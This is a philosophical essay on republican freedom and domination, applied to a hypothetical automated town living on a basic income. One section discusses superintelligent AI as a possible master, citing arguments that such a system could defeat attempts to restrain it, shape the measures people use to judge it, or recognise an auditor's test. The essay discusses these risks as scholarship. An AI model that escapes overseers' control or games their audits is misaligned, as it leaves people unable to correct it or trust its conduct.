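The 990 residents of the hypothetical town will always need what the firms produce. They can be free only if people can depend on others for everything without having a master. Republicans think law makes this possible. When a law stops powerful people from interfering with others at will, the people it protects no longer need anyone's goodwill. Pettit compares such laws to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being in the blood. If a law made the ten owners hand over 40 per cent of their profits, with penalties too heavy for any of them to risk, the residents could stop watching the owners' moods.

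They might have to watch the council's moods instead, since the council would now pay out the money. Pettit answers that a power does not dominate people if they control its use. In his example, a drinker who wants to cut down gives a friend the key to her liquor cabinet and makes him promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. One evening she asks for the key, and he refuses until the next day. He has interfered with her choice, but on her instructions, and she can have the key back by waiting a day. Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that the friend's reasons matter. The friend would dominate her if he kept the key because she annoyed him or because he was worried about her health, even if she waited just as long.

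The state protects citizens from one another, but it should hold its powers as the friend holds the key. The comparison is imperfect, because the drinker can get her key back by herself, while a citizen acting alone can't make a government do anything. Pettit holds that each citizen can ask only for an equal share of control, since anyone with more would have power over the rest. The state must also be unable to take that share away. So besides having elections, citizens must be ready to protect one another by resisting a government that ignores them, through protest, civil disobedience and, in the last resort, revolution.

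### Simpson's argument that nobody can be free in this way

Simpson thinks that a people strong enough to control the state would itself dominate every citizen. His argument has six steps:

1. Anyone with the power to interfere in a person's choices dominates that person unless something outside the power-holder's own will checks it. Kindness and moral conviction do not count as checks.
2. The state has such a power, and in the end only the people can check it.
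3. No citizen can check the state alone, so the people must hold this power together.
4. The people are not an organised body with a will of its own, as a company is. If they nevertheless have power over the state, then people can have a power together simply because they could coordinate.
5. Everyone lives among people who could coordinate against them. Law cannot remove this danger, because the people who enforce the law could join in.
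6. Only self-restraint holds these people back, and by the first step self-restraint is not enough.

It follows that everyone is dominated, including presidents and generals. A republican could avoid this conclusion by denying the fourth step, but then the people would have no power over the state, and the state would dominate everyone.

Simpson supports the fourth step with the example of a group of holidaymakers who see a swimmer in trouble and could pull him out by forming a human chain. If one of them shouts "Can we save him?" before they form the chain, the right answer is yes, although none of them could do it alone.

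For the last two steps, Simpson first imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could together overpower the slave. All three are kind, but the slave would still be wise to flatter them. Simpson then describes a young Dalit, from the bottom of India's caste system, who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. He carries a knife and could fight off one attacker but not several. Every villager has sincerely rejected caste, and he draws his water without thinking about danger. If the villagers' convictions are all that stops them from attacking him, it seems a republican must call him unfree.

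Simpson finds that verdict unbelievable and attributes it to the first step. He concludes that people can be free while others have the power to harm them, provided those others have enough civic virtue not to use it. He adds that this was the older republican view and that Pettit's theory cannot accommodate it.

### Lovett and Pettit on people who merely could act together

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, accept the first three steps and agree that self-restraint is not enough. They reject the idea that people have a power simply because they could coordinate. Their example is a wowho jogs through the same park every evening. Any two of the people living nearby could overpower her, though none could do it alone. Two neighbours who would both like to attack her still can't do it as a pair unless each knows what the other wants, each knows that the other knows,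 and both have a plan in mind, such as a place to meet. They would find it hard to learn what the other wants, because in a healthy society anyone who proposes an attack risks becoming an outcast. The jogger therefore has no reason to flatter every possible pair of neighbours. If two of them did reach an understanding, they would be a gang, and she would need the law's protection.

Citizens can meet the same conditions when a government abuses its power. In a working democracy, everyone knows that people who protest against such an abuse will find support, and civic groups know how to organise that support. The norms that make this possible would also isolate anyone who tried to turn the public against an innocent person, so the people can have the power to resist the state without having the power to persecute a citizen.

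This answer works well for strangers but less well for small groups. Lovett and Pettit concede that three masters could easily reach an agreement, so the slave may have good reason to fear them already. They say he is not yet dominated and fears only that he soon will be. But a man with good reason to flatter three people is the sort of person republicans set out to describe as unfree. The town's ten owners are much more like the three masters than like the jogger's neighbours, since they could easily agree on a blacklist.

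### A game about acting together

*Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (Ingham and Lovett, 2019) restates the reply as a simple game. Two people can stop a third from doing something only if both contribute. Suppose each gains 10 if the third is stopped and loses 3 by contributing. If both contribute, each comes out 7 ahead. If only one does, that person loses 3. If neither does, both get 0. Each should therefore contribute if they expect the other to, and otherwise hold back. The pair can settle lastingly into either both contributing or both holding back. If they expect each other to hold back, they will do nothing even if the value of success rises from 10 to 10,000.

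Ingham and Lovett conclude that a group has the power to stop someone's choice only if two things are true:

- if the members acted together, the person would give way; and
- if each of them wanted it enough, they would in fact act together.

Groups of strangers usually do not meet the second condition. Neither do the villagers at the well, if each believes that the others have also rejected caste. A villager who privately went back to the old prejudice would expect no help in enforcing it and would probably stay at home. But if everyone assumes that villagers in general will help enforce caste, the Dalit is dominated even when the few people around him reject it. His freedom depends on what the villagers expect of one another as well as on what each believes.

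Even effective law cannot stop someone who doesn't mind going to prison, so Ingham and Lovett also need a standard for when a power is checked well enough. They ask whether people would act differently if everyone knew for certain that its holder would never use it. Under ordinary law, a woman's flatmate could keep her indoors only by risking prison, and nobody would act differently on learning that the flatmate would never do so. By contrast, when a husband has a legal right to stop his wife from working, she may be sure he would never use it, but employers are not, so they don't try to recruit her, and she has less reason to train. She and the employers would act differently if everyone knew he would never use this right, so his power still matters.

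The same test applies to a resident who lives on the council's payments. If landlords ask outspoken residents for larger deposits in case the council stops their payments, the law has not yet made those payments secure, even if the council has never stopped anyone's.

In *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, Moen (2023) argues that people protected by law still depend on one another's wills, citing *Freedom and Trust* (2019), Simpson's rejoinder to Lovett and Pettit. His reason is that legal protection depends on officials, whom citizens control through shared norms, and those norms can change. People do depend on one another in this way, but that counts against republicans only if freedom requires a guarantee, and the standard Ingham and Lovett propose does not require one.

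Another objection, from Kolodny, is that a people able to check the state can harm anyone it likes by lifting the check and letting the state do the harm. Pettit replies in his 2026 paper that the people are a team with a few ready-made plans, like lifeguards who have drilled for certain emergencies. They have plans for voting, going to court and protesting, but none for everyone to stop checking the state at once. Similarly, drivers who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road don't thereby have the power to attack cyclists together.

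This answer fits elections badly, because an election gives voters a ready-made plan for putting a party in office, and that party may have promised to cut off an unpopular minority. The town's 990 would probably not vote to end payments for everyone, but they might vote to end them for recent arrivals. Pettit would rely on general rules and independent courts to stop this. Ingham and Lovett admit that popular control shifts discretion without removing it, because either the majority or the officials must decide what the laws will be. For people who live on a public payment, those decisions include how much they receive.

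### Whether citizens could still make misrule costly

None of these writers discusses automation, and their dispute is almost entirely about the second condition, whether people would act together. Ingham and Lovett assume that the first condition also holds, so that officials give way when enough citizens vote against them, protest and petition. They think the subjects of the old European monarchies were weak because they could not coordinate. Those subjects would have had taxes and labour to withhold if they had managed to coordinate.

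In an automated town, people might coordinate perfectly and still be weak. Suppose the council illegally stops paying 50 of its critics, and the other 940 residents march on the town hall the next morning. No work stops, because none of them has a job, and tax revenue doesn't fall, because it all comes from the firms. If the march doesn't hurt the council in some other way, the residents fail the first condition. The defence against Simpson therefore does assume that citizens can make misrule damaging to those in power, though they need not do so by withholding labour.

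Voters can threaten to remove officials from office. An election also makes it much easier for people to act together, since it gives everyone a date, a place and a public count. A court ruling that the 50 must get their money would help in a similar way, because residents and officials would all know that the council had broken the law. But the 50 would still not be paid if the machines that ran the payment system did not carry out the vote or the ruling.

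Divided government looks more promising because it can work even if nobody needs the residents for anything. Pettit thinks the rule of law may require splitting the state into bodies that check one another. Simpson, making a different point, describes a nuclear launch that requires three officials to turn their keys at the same moment. The town could build a similar lock into its payment system and its police robots. Payments would continue by default, and the council, the court and an elected auditor would all have to agree before anyone could stop one or send robots against a crowd. Any of the three could then prevent an abuse by doing nothing. Simpson allows that machines might one day protect people without depending on anyone's will, which social norms cannot do because they need people to enforce them. The lock would fail, though, if the same faction captured all three offices, or if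 the engineers who maintained the robots could bypass it. Those engineers would probably answer to the town's ten owners.

Even after full automation, a town could keep officials who can refuse orders as a check on its government, by reserving some essential work for people by law. If only human officers could make arrests or cancel payments, a council that wanted to do either illegally would have to find officers willing to help. Employing them would cost money, and a government could bribe or vet a few dozen officers more easily than it could an army. The government would also be tempted to drop the rule in an emergency, when residents would need it most.

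Ownership could give residents something to withhold, but only if it came with real control over the machines. The right to leave, one of Pettit's safeguards against the state, would protect them much less. When a worker emigrates today, the government loses a taxpayer. A council that pays each resident $40,000 a year would instead save that amount whenever a critic left, and the critic would need to find another town willing to pay it.

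These checks also need people who care enough to use them. Lovett and Pettit warn of democracies whose citizens are so indifferent to politics, "bought off" by "bread and circuses", that nobody joins a protest against an abuse of power. People who are comfortable but dependent might easily become this indifferent, although they would also have more time for politics than most people have ever had. Lovett and Pettit hope that memories of successful resistance will serve as a blueprint for the next occasion, but memories of a general strike would be little use as a blueprint once AI systems produce everything people depend on.

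Moen argues that to secure this much vigilance, a state must encourage its citizens to value political life, and so cannot be neutral about how they should live. A resident who would rather garden than go to political meetings remains free only while enough of his neighbours go.

Law can therefore free people who depend on others for everything, but only while someone can impose serious consequences on those who break it. Workers have held much of that power without anyone planning it, and in an automated economy people would have to design a replacement.

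### Being beneath other people

Kolodny thinks republicans misidentify what is wrong with having a master. In his view, people have a claim against standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy. In a review of Kolodny's book *The Pecking Order*, Wilson (2024) explains that such hierarchies consist of inequalities in power, authority or regard, where regard includes respect, courtesy and a willingness to serve someone's interests. These inequalities are less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, if they are brief, easy to escape or limited in scope, or if the people are equals in some other relationship.

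Only human beings can be superiors in this sense. A crowd of strangers who might gang up on someone is nobody's superior, so Kolodny avoids the problem that Simpson raises for republicans. The state still worries him because the people who run it have power over everyone else. Part of his solution is popular control, which Wilson describes as the people's ability to choose the highest officials, overrule them and give them instructions.

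Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, argues that some of the objections to republicans in Kolodny's book lose their force if domination lies in social structures, as the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke holds. Kolodny (2025) replies in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* that Gädeke's republicanism is really an account of hierarchy. He thinks it tends to confirm that the concern with domination is an "unstable amalgam" of two other concerns, a wish for protection against invasion and an objection to hierarchy. To separate the two, he imagines a place where drivers often give lifts to white hitchhikers and never to black ones. Refusing someone a lift doesn't seem to interfere with their choices, but something is plainly wrong.

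Pettit accepts that hierarchy is an evil but denies that republicans were trying to describe it. The victims of masters and despots, he says, complain mainly about the power held over them, whatever rank goes with it. He also thinks Kolodny's view gives law too small a role. For Kolodny, unequal power makes one person inferior to another only if the stronger party uses or welcomes the power, or the weaker party responds with fear or gratitude. Pettit infers that either of them could end the inferiority by changing their attitude. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. If inferiority were the whole problem, Pettit argues, it would be enough for Torvald to mean well and regret having the power. Nora might even have a duty to be defiant, and could blame herself if she remained submissive.

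The point about Torvald is too quick. By Pettit's own summary, being grateful that someone leaves a power unused can be enough to make a person inferior, so a grateful Nora would still be inferior to even the most reluctant husband. Pettit's point about Nora is stronger, because a more defiant attitude is an odd remedy to offer a dependent person. It would also be fragile, since a defiant Nora would still have to live with whatever Torvald decided. In *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, Sharp (2023) questions whether Kolodny's view adequately explains why hierarchy is objectionable in itself.

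The 990 residents each live comfortably on 40,000 dollars a year. If the money is a gift from the ten owners, the residents are unfree on Pettit's view, however kind the owners are. Simpson is more lenient, since he holds that people with enough inner restraint do not threaten anyone's freedom. To rely on his view, though, the residents would have to trust the character of the owners and, later, of their heirs. On Kolodny's view, the gifts make the owners the residents' superiors, especially if the residents feel grateful for them.

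If the money instead comes from the council, under a law that the residents control and can enforce, Pettit's complaint no longer applies, provided the owners cannot use their remaining wealth to control anyone. Kolodny could still object if the rest of the town treated the ten owners as its betters. Even with their income secured by law, residents might find that the owners get a more respectful hearing at every public meeting.

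## Whether the AI systems themselves could be the masters

So far, people have held all the power in the town, as owners, councillors or residents acting together. But AI systems run the firms, and they could also run the payments and the police. If an AI system decides whether a resident gets next month's payment, it is less obvious who her master is.

If a machine carries out its owners' orders, the machine is only a means of control and the owners are the masters, even of a courier who takes instructions from an app all day. *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* describes ride-hailing and food delivery this way, arguing that algorithms help a company's owners and managers dominate its workers.

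If the machine instead carries out rules that citizens control, it resembles the friend who keeps the drinker's key, and the residents need not have a master. But if it acts on its own judgement and nobody can overrule it, the ten owners depend on it as much as their neighbours do, and their legal title to the firms is worth little. The same payments could arrive every month in all three cases, so a resident might not notice if an engineer gained secret access to the machine or if it stopped following instructions.

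### Sparrow's argument about pets

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it and, with luck, might become their pets. Many researchers who share his worry have tried to work out how to make such machines friendly, meaning that they care about human welfare. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) argues that friendliness would not make people free. A dog with a kind owner may have the run of the house, but only because the owner allows it. Similarly, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could interfere in human choices whenever it liked, however friendly it was.

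Sparrow argues that people would not be free under a friendly AI even if it asked them what they wanted and then did it, because power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". The powerful must justify what they do in terms that people accept, and they must lose their power if they fail to convince. Consultation meets only the first of these conditions. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but the writers who want a friendly superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to restrain it, which is why they want it to be friendly.

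Engineers might try to build an AI that never wants to harm anyone. Sparrow thinks people would still be at its mercy as long as it could harm them if its wishes changed. He thinks they would be free only if the AI were incapable of wanting to harm them, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Fixing the AI's motives would also preserve any mistake in its idea of what is good for people.

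Pettit's theory may leave more room for such limits than Sparrow suggests. Pettit does not count self-restraint as a check, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he makes an exception for inner obstacles that disable someone in the way a deep-seated neurosis does. A built-in limit that made an AI system permanently unable to choose to harm people might qualify. The residents would then need to know who could remove it. Engineers who could remove it would be the masters, but if nobody could, the residents would have to live with any mistakes the engineers had made.

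Sparrow expects people under a superintelligence to pander to it, much as cats and dogs try to please the people who feed them. He takes no position on whether superintelligence is likely, but says that anyone who believes research could produce it should reconsider whether to do that research.

His argument applies only to machines that people cannot overrule, and full automation does not by itself imply such machines. A robot can grow all the food without being able to outwit the people who control it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) examines how much control would survive a large gap in ability. Rost considers the most favourable case, in which the law gives a superintelligent system authority over a limited matter, such as checking compliance with a treaty. Human institutions have the legal right to suspend or dissolve the system, its mandate needs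 regular renewal, and it really is trying to do its job. Rost still thinks it would dominate people, because a legal right to overrule it is not enough if nobody can exercise that right in practice. Republicans usually respond to domination by redesigning institutions or replacing officials, and neither would narrow the gap in ability. Legislatures might also widen the gap in effect by lawfully voting to hand over one matter after another, because the system had handled the last one so well.

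Rost allows that several systems with different aims might check one another. People would then depend on the systems not joining forces, much as the town's residents depend on the ten owners not agreeing on a blacklist.

### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, breaks Sparrow's argument into steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
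3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them, so they should not want one to exist.

Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God, defined as an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good agent. People could not overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal, and God's goodness, like an AI's friendliness, is not an outside check. By Sparrow's reasoning, people should not want God to exist. Yet many people do, including some who don't believe God exists, and they need to find a fault in the argument. They cannot easily say that a being unable to want evil is not a real agent, since few people think this is true of God.

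Luck rejects the premise that looks safest, that people should want to be free. Luck thinks they should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while some rightly motivated power can still override them when that is right. In Luck's main example, a decadent future humanity decides to destroy alien civilisations before they can become a threat. An AI that could never act against human interests would let this happen, while one that could would step in. Luck thinks the future with intervention is better, even though people have a master in it. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that children could not get the care and intimacy they need if parents had no unchecked power over them, though Luck does not claim that adults are like children.

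The drawback is that having a master would no longer be grounds for complaint by itself. The slaves of the kindly master would have to show that he was the wrong sort of master, and republicans wanted to spare them that argument. Somebody would also have to judge whether an AI was the right sort, and people who could not overrule it might be unable to judge it either. Rost points out that a far more capable system could anticipate and shape the measures people used to assess its record. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be fit for the role.

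The example of the aliens also supports less than Luck needs. Preventing a massacre doesn't require power over what people eat, say or do for a living. A republican could welcome a guardian that had only the power to prevent massacres, for the aliens' sake, and still object to a general master. It is doubtful, though, that a guardian strong enough to stop all of humanity would keep to such a narrow role. The comparison with God will not persuade everyone either, since a reader with no wish for God to exist can accept Sparrow's reasoning in both cases.

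### Whether a master has to be an agent

Sparrow and Luck both discuss a superintelligence that is an agent with aims of its own. Pettit and Lovett use "agent" to mean something that can act intentionally on beliefs and desires. On their view, only agents can dominate, so a payroll program cannot be anyone's master, however many people depend on it.

Whether an AI system could have the agency to be a master is disputed. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) argues that algorithms have no agency in the biological sense, because computers keep hardware and software separate while living things integrate the physical and the symbolic. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency if it can reach a goal without detailed instructions, affects the world without a human intermediary, pursues goals, and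 plans far ahead. An AI that ran a town's economy unaided would have all four features.

The biological argument does not settle the question for republicans, who already count companies and states as agents, although those consist of people. A resident's more practical concern is whether her behaviour could affect how the system treats her. If the system would cut the income of people who criticise it, she has a reason to keep quiet, whether or not it has beliefs in the full sense.

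Other philosophers think there can be domination without an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions warehouses where algorithms assign work, cut workers' paid hours and even dismiss them, usually with no way for the workers to contest the decision. Gädeke, who locates domination in social structures, gives the example of a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower men as well as women, but she thinks the men are not dominated, because they would have the law on their side. She thinks the women are dominated even when no mugger is there. On this view, software with no will could dominate newcomers to the town if its rules gave them a lower standing than everyone else.

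The usual reply is that particular agents do the dominating. This seems right in the warehouse, where managers chose the software and could switch it off. It is less convincing if nobody can switch the software off and the software has no will of its own. The people who depend on it would then, strictly speaking, have no master, much like farmers who depend on rain. They could still blame the state for leaving them in that position.

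Kolodny's view has more trouble with machines that have a will. He describes the ideal, in a phrase Pettit quotes, as "having no other individual as master", and he thinks only human beings can be superiors. If an AI ruled everyone, people would therefore have no superiors, even if they all lived as its pets. On his view they might have other complaints, but they couldn't object to hierarchy, which is odd when the whole species has lost control of its affairs.

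### Replacing officials with software

If software has no will, it may be safer than an official. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) point out in *Rule by Automation* that even good laws need people to apply them. A police officer who may search anyone under "reasonable suspicion" has a lot of choice about whom to search. Pettit accepts such discretion if citizens share control of the law and can contest decisions, but Sparks and Jayaram think the person searched is still subject to the officer's will, whether it is good or bad. Software could apply the same rules to everyone, and its decisions would be easier to predict and would not depend on whether anyone had been polite to it.

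One objection is that software carries out the will of whoever designs it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that designers at least have to set the criteria in advance instead of deciding case by case. They also give conditions under which the system would not impose the designers' own will: the people's representatives put it in place, citizens can contest its decisions, and it gives weight only to factors that everyone can accept. A bank's loan algorithm fails these conditions because customers have no say over the bankers. Letting people appeal to a human would bring back some discretion, but Sparks and Jayaram think removing it from the original decision is still an improvement.

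Sparks and Jayaram are uneasy that replacing officials with software takes away a form of influence that even powerless people have. An official who treats someone badly may have to face that person's anger. People can criticise software but cannot sensibly resent it, and its designers can say they did not foresee the result. In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram make an exception for highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, which they regard as remote from their concerns. Such an AI would also undermine their main argument, because it could dominate people itself.

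*Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) focuses more on the people who control the software than on the software itself. Its examples come from advertising and social media, where companies can change what users see at will and are accountable to almost nobody. When Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, the company had to decide whether to allow it, and the victims had no authority over the decision. Leaving a platform offers little protection, because the people who stay on it still help elect the politicians who make everyone's laws. Companies also release new products faster than legislatures can regulate them, and many operate in countries whose governments have little power over them.

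Hamilton considers this compatible with Sparks and Jayaram's argument, because they too require citizens to have control. Their paper sometimes attributes domination to the algorithms themselves, but its examples are better described as domination by executives. The examples also concern influence over what people see and think, which is hard to measure, whereas power over people's income is easier to identify and harder to escape. Maas argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems, including some that seem harmless. Software that pays people's living costs would be a clear example.

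### A benefits system run by AI

Suppose a town council pays each adult $40,000 a year, but stops paying anyone who spends more than 90 days a year away without a good reason. One resident, who has campaigned against the council, spends 120 days away looking after her sick father. If an official decides what counts as a good reason, she would be wise to stay on friendly terms with him, because he could stop her payments.

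The council replaces him with an AI system and publishes a list of good reasons, which includes caring for a parent. The system checks the hospital's records and pays her. She no longer has to think about the official's mood, which is the gain Sparks and Jayaram have in mind. The council also had to decide openly whether caring for a parent should count, which the official might have settled quietly. An essay in Boston Review (2024) discusses a similar hope, that algorithms will force institutions to make deliberate choices and so open them to political argument.

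But suppose a firm belonging to one of the ten owners supplies the system and can update it overnight. The firm could remove caring for parents from the list, or make the system treat campaigning as a sign of fraud. The resident now depends on the supplier instead of an official. The supplier is more dangerous in one respect, because it could stop all 1,000 payments at once, while the official could harm only the people whose files reached his desk.

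General rules give her some protection. If the supplier cut the limit from 90 days to 60 to catch one critic, the change would probably catch other people too, and they would complain. A hidden rule aimed at campaigners would not catch those other people, so the residents need a way to find it. An auditor could submit pairs of invented files that are identical except that one applicant has campaigned, and see whether the system treats them alike. The auditor would not need to understand how the system reasons, but the test would fail if the system could recognise it. The town could also set up a human panel with the power to restore payments but not to stop them. The resident would then have someone to argue with and, if necessary, to blame. She might still have reason to flatter the panel, but only after her payments had been stopped.

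Suppose the council gives a much more capable AI one instruction, to keep everyone well provided for, and leaves the details to it. The AI may treat the resident generously, but if nobody can overrule it, she has to work out what it rewards, and so do the councillors and the ten owners. The council may have a legal right to switch it off. But if nothing else can make the payments, switching it off would cost the residents about 110,000 dollars a day in total, and the council would hesitate to do it even when it had good reason to.

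A simple backup program that sent everyone the same payment would make the switch usable again. It would not have to account for sick fathers or days spent away, because a payment without conditions leaves far less for any official, supplier or machine to decide.

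## Paying everyone a basic income

A universal basic income (UBI) is the best-known proposal for supporting people whose work nobody wants to buy, and several people who run AI companies have taken it up. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who suggests funding it by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Elon Musk goes further and predicts a "universal high income". Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May 2026 that he no longer thought fixed cash payments alone would be enough. Republican political theorists have defended a basic income for other reasons, which originally had little to do with automation.

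### A way out of a job or a marriage

Pettit made the republican case for a basic income in a 2007 article, "A Republican Right to Basic Income?". If the income is enough to live on, a worker with a bullying boss can resign, and a wife with no earnings can leave her husband. Both women benefit even if they stay, because the boss and the husband know that the women could leave and so have less power over them.

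Pettit wants the payment to be adequate and unconditional. Nobody could leave a job for a payment too small to live on, and a payment with conditions would put people at the mercy of the official who decides whether they qualify. He also wants everyone to receive it, including the rich, because it would then have far more defenders than a benefit for poor people alone, which depends on the goodwill of voters who get nothing from it.

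In *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), the philosopher Karl Widerquist argues that a basic income secures the status of a free person, which he equates with "the power to say no". He distinguishes this status from having more or fewer options. On his account, people lack it if they can meet their basic needs only by working for someone else, even if they can choose whom to work for.

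Widerquist illustrates this with a student who drives home to Nevada every year, past a casino that stands alone in the desert. The odds favour the house, but nobody has to play. Twenty years later, casinos own the whole state. The student cannot eat or sleep anywhere without an owner's permission, and the only legal way to get it is to work for one of them. Each owner can truthfully say that nobody has to work for him in particular. A democratic revolution then turns the casinos into a single cooperative, whose members try to share its products fairly. Widerquist does not think this is enough if people still have to serve goals that others have chosen, because a majority that makes poor people work for their keep has become their boss.

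### When there is no job to leave

The owners in Widerquist's story want people's labour. Those in the hypothetical town do not, so even without a basic income none of the 990 residents would be a forced labourer, but they would have nothing to live on. With the income, they could still refuse an owner's offer, but the owner would lose nothing if they did. Workers who can say no to a bad job often get a better offer, and full automation would remove this bargaining power.

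Jubb (2008), in *Basic Income, Republican Freedom, and Effective Market Power*, argues that people are free in a market if they have either a right to leave it or effective power within it. The residents would have neither when dealing with the firms that sell them food and housing, because they cannot go without these things and no firm would suffer much from losing one customer.

The income would protect them much better from one another. Suppose the council pays each adult $40,000 a year, and a resident wants to leave her husband, who owns their house. She can use her payment to rent somewhere else. If the council paid couples jointly, into an account that he controlled, she would need his permission to spend any of the $80,000. Paying individuals instead of households matters more as jobs disappear, because fewer women can then gain independence by earning wages.

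A tenant with a steady income can likewise leave a landlord who pries into her life, as long as another landlord will have her. It is harder to protect people from creditors. A resident who borrows $50,000 might sign over $15,000 a year of her future payments. She would then have $25,000 a year to live on, and her lender could demand more if she missed an instalment. The town could forbid people to pledge their payments. That would make borrowing difficult, but without a ban some residents would have to live on whatever their lenders let them keep.

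A resident's income still comes from the council, however many private relationships she leaves. The town has only one council, so she can't switch to another the way a worker who quits one employer can apply to a different one.

### Who controls the payment and what it buys

If the council cuts its tax on the firms' profits from 40 per cent to 30, each adult's payment falls to $30,000. The owners can also lower the payment without any change in the law. If they shift a fifth of their profits to a subsidiary in another town, a 40 per cent tax raises only $32 million, and each adult gets $32,000. The owners might persuade the council to drop a plan they dislike just by threatening to shift profits.

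Whoever runs the payment system can harm people merely by paying late. A basic income of $40,000 a year comes to about $3,330 a month. A resident with no savings and $1,500 of rent due on the first of the month could lose her flat if that money arrived three weeks late, and the council could blame a technical fault.

Even an unconditional payment needs a list of recipients. If the council pays only residents, somebody has to decide who counts as one. If a rental contract is the proof, a tenant whose landlord refuses to renew it can lose her income as well as her home. If prisoners receive nothing, a council that wants to stop a critic's payment can look for something to prosecute her for.

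Owners can also reduce what a basic income buys by raising prices. Suppose one of the ten owners has all the town's rented homes and raises the rent of each of the 990 residents by $10,000 a year. He collects an extra $9.9 million. The council taxes this at 40 per cent and returns $3,960 to each adult, so each tenant ends up $6,040 worse off even though nobody has cut the basic income. To make up the whole loss, the council would have to raise the payment to $50,000 per adult, which would require a tax rate of about 45.5 per cent, and the landlord could then raise the rent again.

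Competition would deal with this better than raising taxes each time rents rise. If all ten owners let homes and could build more, one who overcharged would lose tenants. But competition does little when the owners agree on prices or when supply is fixed, as with land. A resident could also go hungry, even with $40,000 in the bank, if all ten owners refused to serve them. The town would therefore need a law requiring essential suppliers to serve everyone, as many countries require of water and electricity companies.

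### Whether being able to leave is enough

Even when jobs were plentiful, critics doubted that a basic income would free people. Drugge (2025), in *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?*, argues that its supporters overlook how much people dread a fall in income. People judge a loss by what they have now, and they have usually taken on rent, mortgages and other bills to match their income. Workers who are safe from poverty can therefore still fear dismissal, though republicans often assume they have little reason to.

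Unemployment insurance can replace more of a worker's lost income than a basic income could. In Denmark in 2022, according to figures Drugge cites, a single person without children who had earned 67 per cent of the average wage kept 78 per cent of that income after losing the job, compared with an OECD average of 65 per cent. At the Danish rate, a worker who took home $4,000 a month would lose $880 a month. If a basic income of $1,500 replaced the insurance, she would lose $2,500 and have more reason to fear her boss.

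A basic income is more certain than insurance because it arrives whether or not a worker has a job, whereas insurance has eligibility rules that officials apply. Even generous insurance may not help a worker stand up to her boss if she cannot count on qualifying. Drugge therefore expects that replacing insurance with a basic income would make many regular employees more dependent on their employers, but would help gig workers and others whom insurance tends to miss. It would also reduce officials' power over claimants, which is a bigger gain in countries where officials are unreliable.

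Simon Birnbaum and Jurgen De Wispelaere add that besides wages, a job brings status, pension rights and, in some countries, health insurance, all of which people fear losing. The political theorist Stuart White replies that a government can provide health insurance separately, and Drugge agrees, though no government can easily replace the status.

Much of this argument would no longer apply once the jobs were gone. Unemployment insurance supports people while they look for work, so it would not help people whom nobody will ever hire. Employers would also have no power over people they did not employ. People would still dread losing income, but that income would now be the payment itself. A resident who has built her life around $40,000 a year will badly want to avoid falling to $30,000, even if she could live on that. A generous payment can therefore give the payer more power over her than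 a small one. Certainty about the payment would also matter more, because it would be her whole income. Many people would still miss the standing that work gave them.

Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, raises a different objection. Bryan accepts that a large enough basic income would give workers what labour republicans say they lack, a reasonable alternative to working for an owner. But Bryan thinks people could still be dominated, because they might need owners' cooperation to make a living in some other way. Someone who leaves a job to write apps depends on the terms Apple and Google set for their app stores. Whole towns can be in this position. In 2017, 238 American cities competed to host Amazon's second headquarters, offering tax breaks, new infrastructure, renamed streets and even an exclusive airport lounge.

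So Bryan adds a second test. People are free producers only if those whose cooperation they need must take their interests into account. Ordinary regulation often fails this test, since it stops companies from abusing their power but leaves them to decide where to invest. Bryan thinks workers' cooperatives or public control of investment would do better.

The complaint behind the test about producers still applies in a town where people do not need to produce anything, perhaps more strongly, even though the test itself is hard to apply there. A resident who wanted to open a restaurant would have to lease robots and computing power from the owners, and could not make up for a lack of money by working long hours. A town that lived on taxes from AI firms would have even more reason than those 238 cities to offer the firms whatever they wanted. A basic income does not change this, because it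 gives residents money to spend but leaves all investment decisions with the people who already make them.

Bryan sees more promise in a guarantee that the state will employ anyone who wants a job. Under full automation such jobs would exist mainly to keep people busy. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) report in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that tying payments to work would then make sense only if work had benefits that people did not take into account themselves, such as political stability, social contact or a structured day. A republican would also object that a supervisor who can report someone for idleness has power over that person's income.

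### Who would pay

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Governments should then mainly tax consumption. In the second, AI systems, or owners who already have everything they want to buy, reinvest most of the output in more machines. Consumption taxes would miss that output, so governments should tax AI capital directly.

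Their case for consumption taxes rests on the fact that a permanent consumption tax at rate t has the same effect as taking a share t/(1 + t) of people's wages and of the wealth they already hold. At 25 per cent, the share is 0.25/1.25, or a fifth. When there are no wages left, the tax falls entirely on existing wealth. It also treats spending now and later alike, so it gives the owners no reason to invest less.

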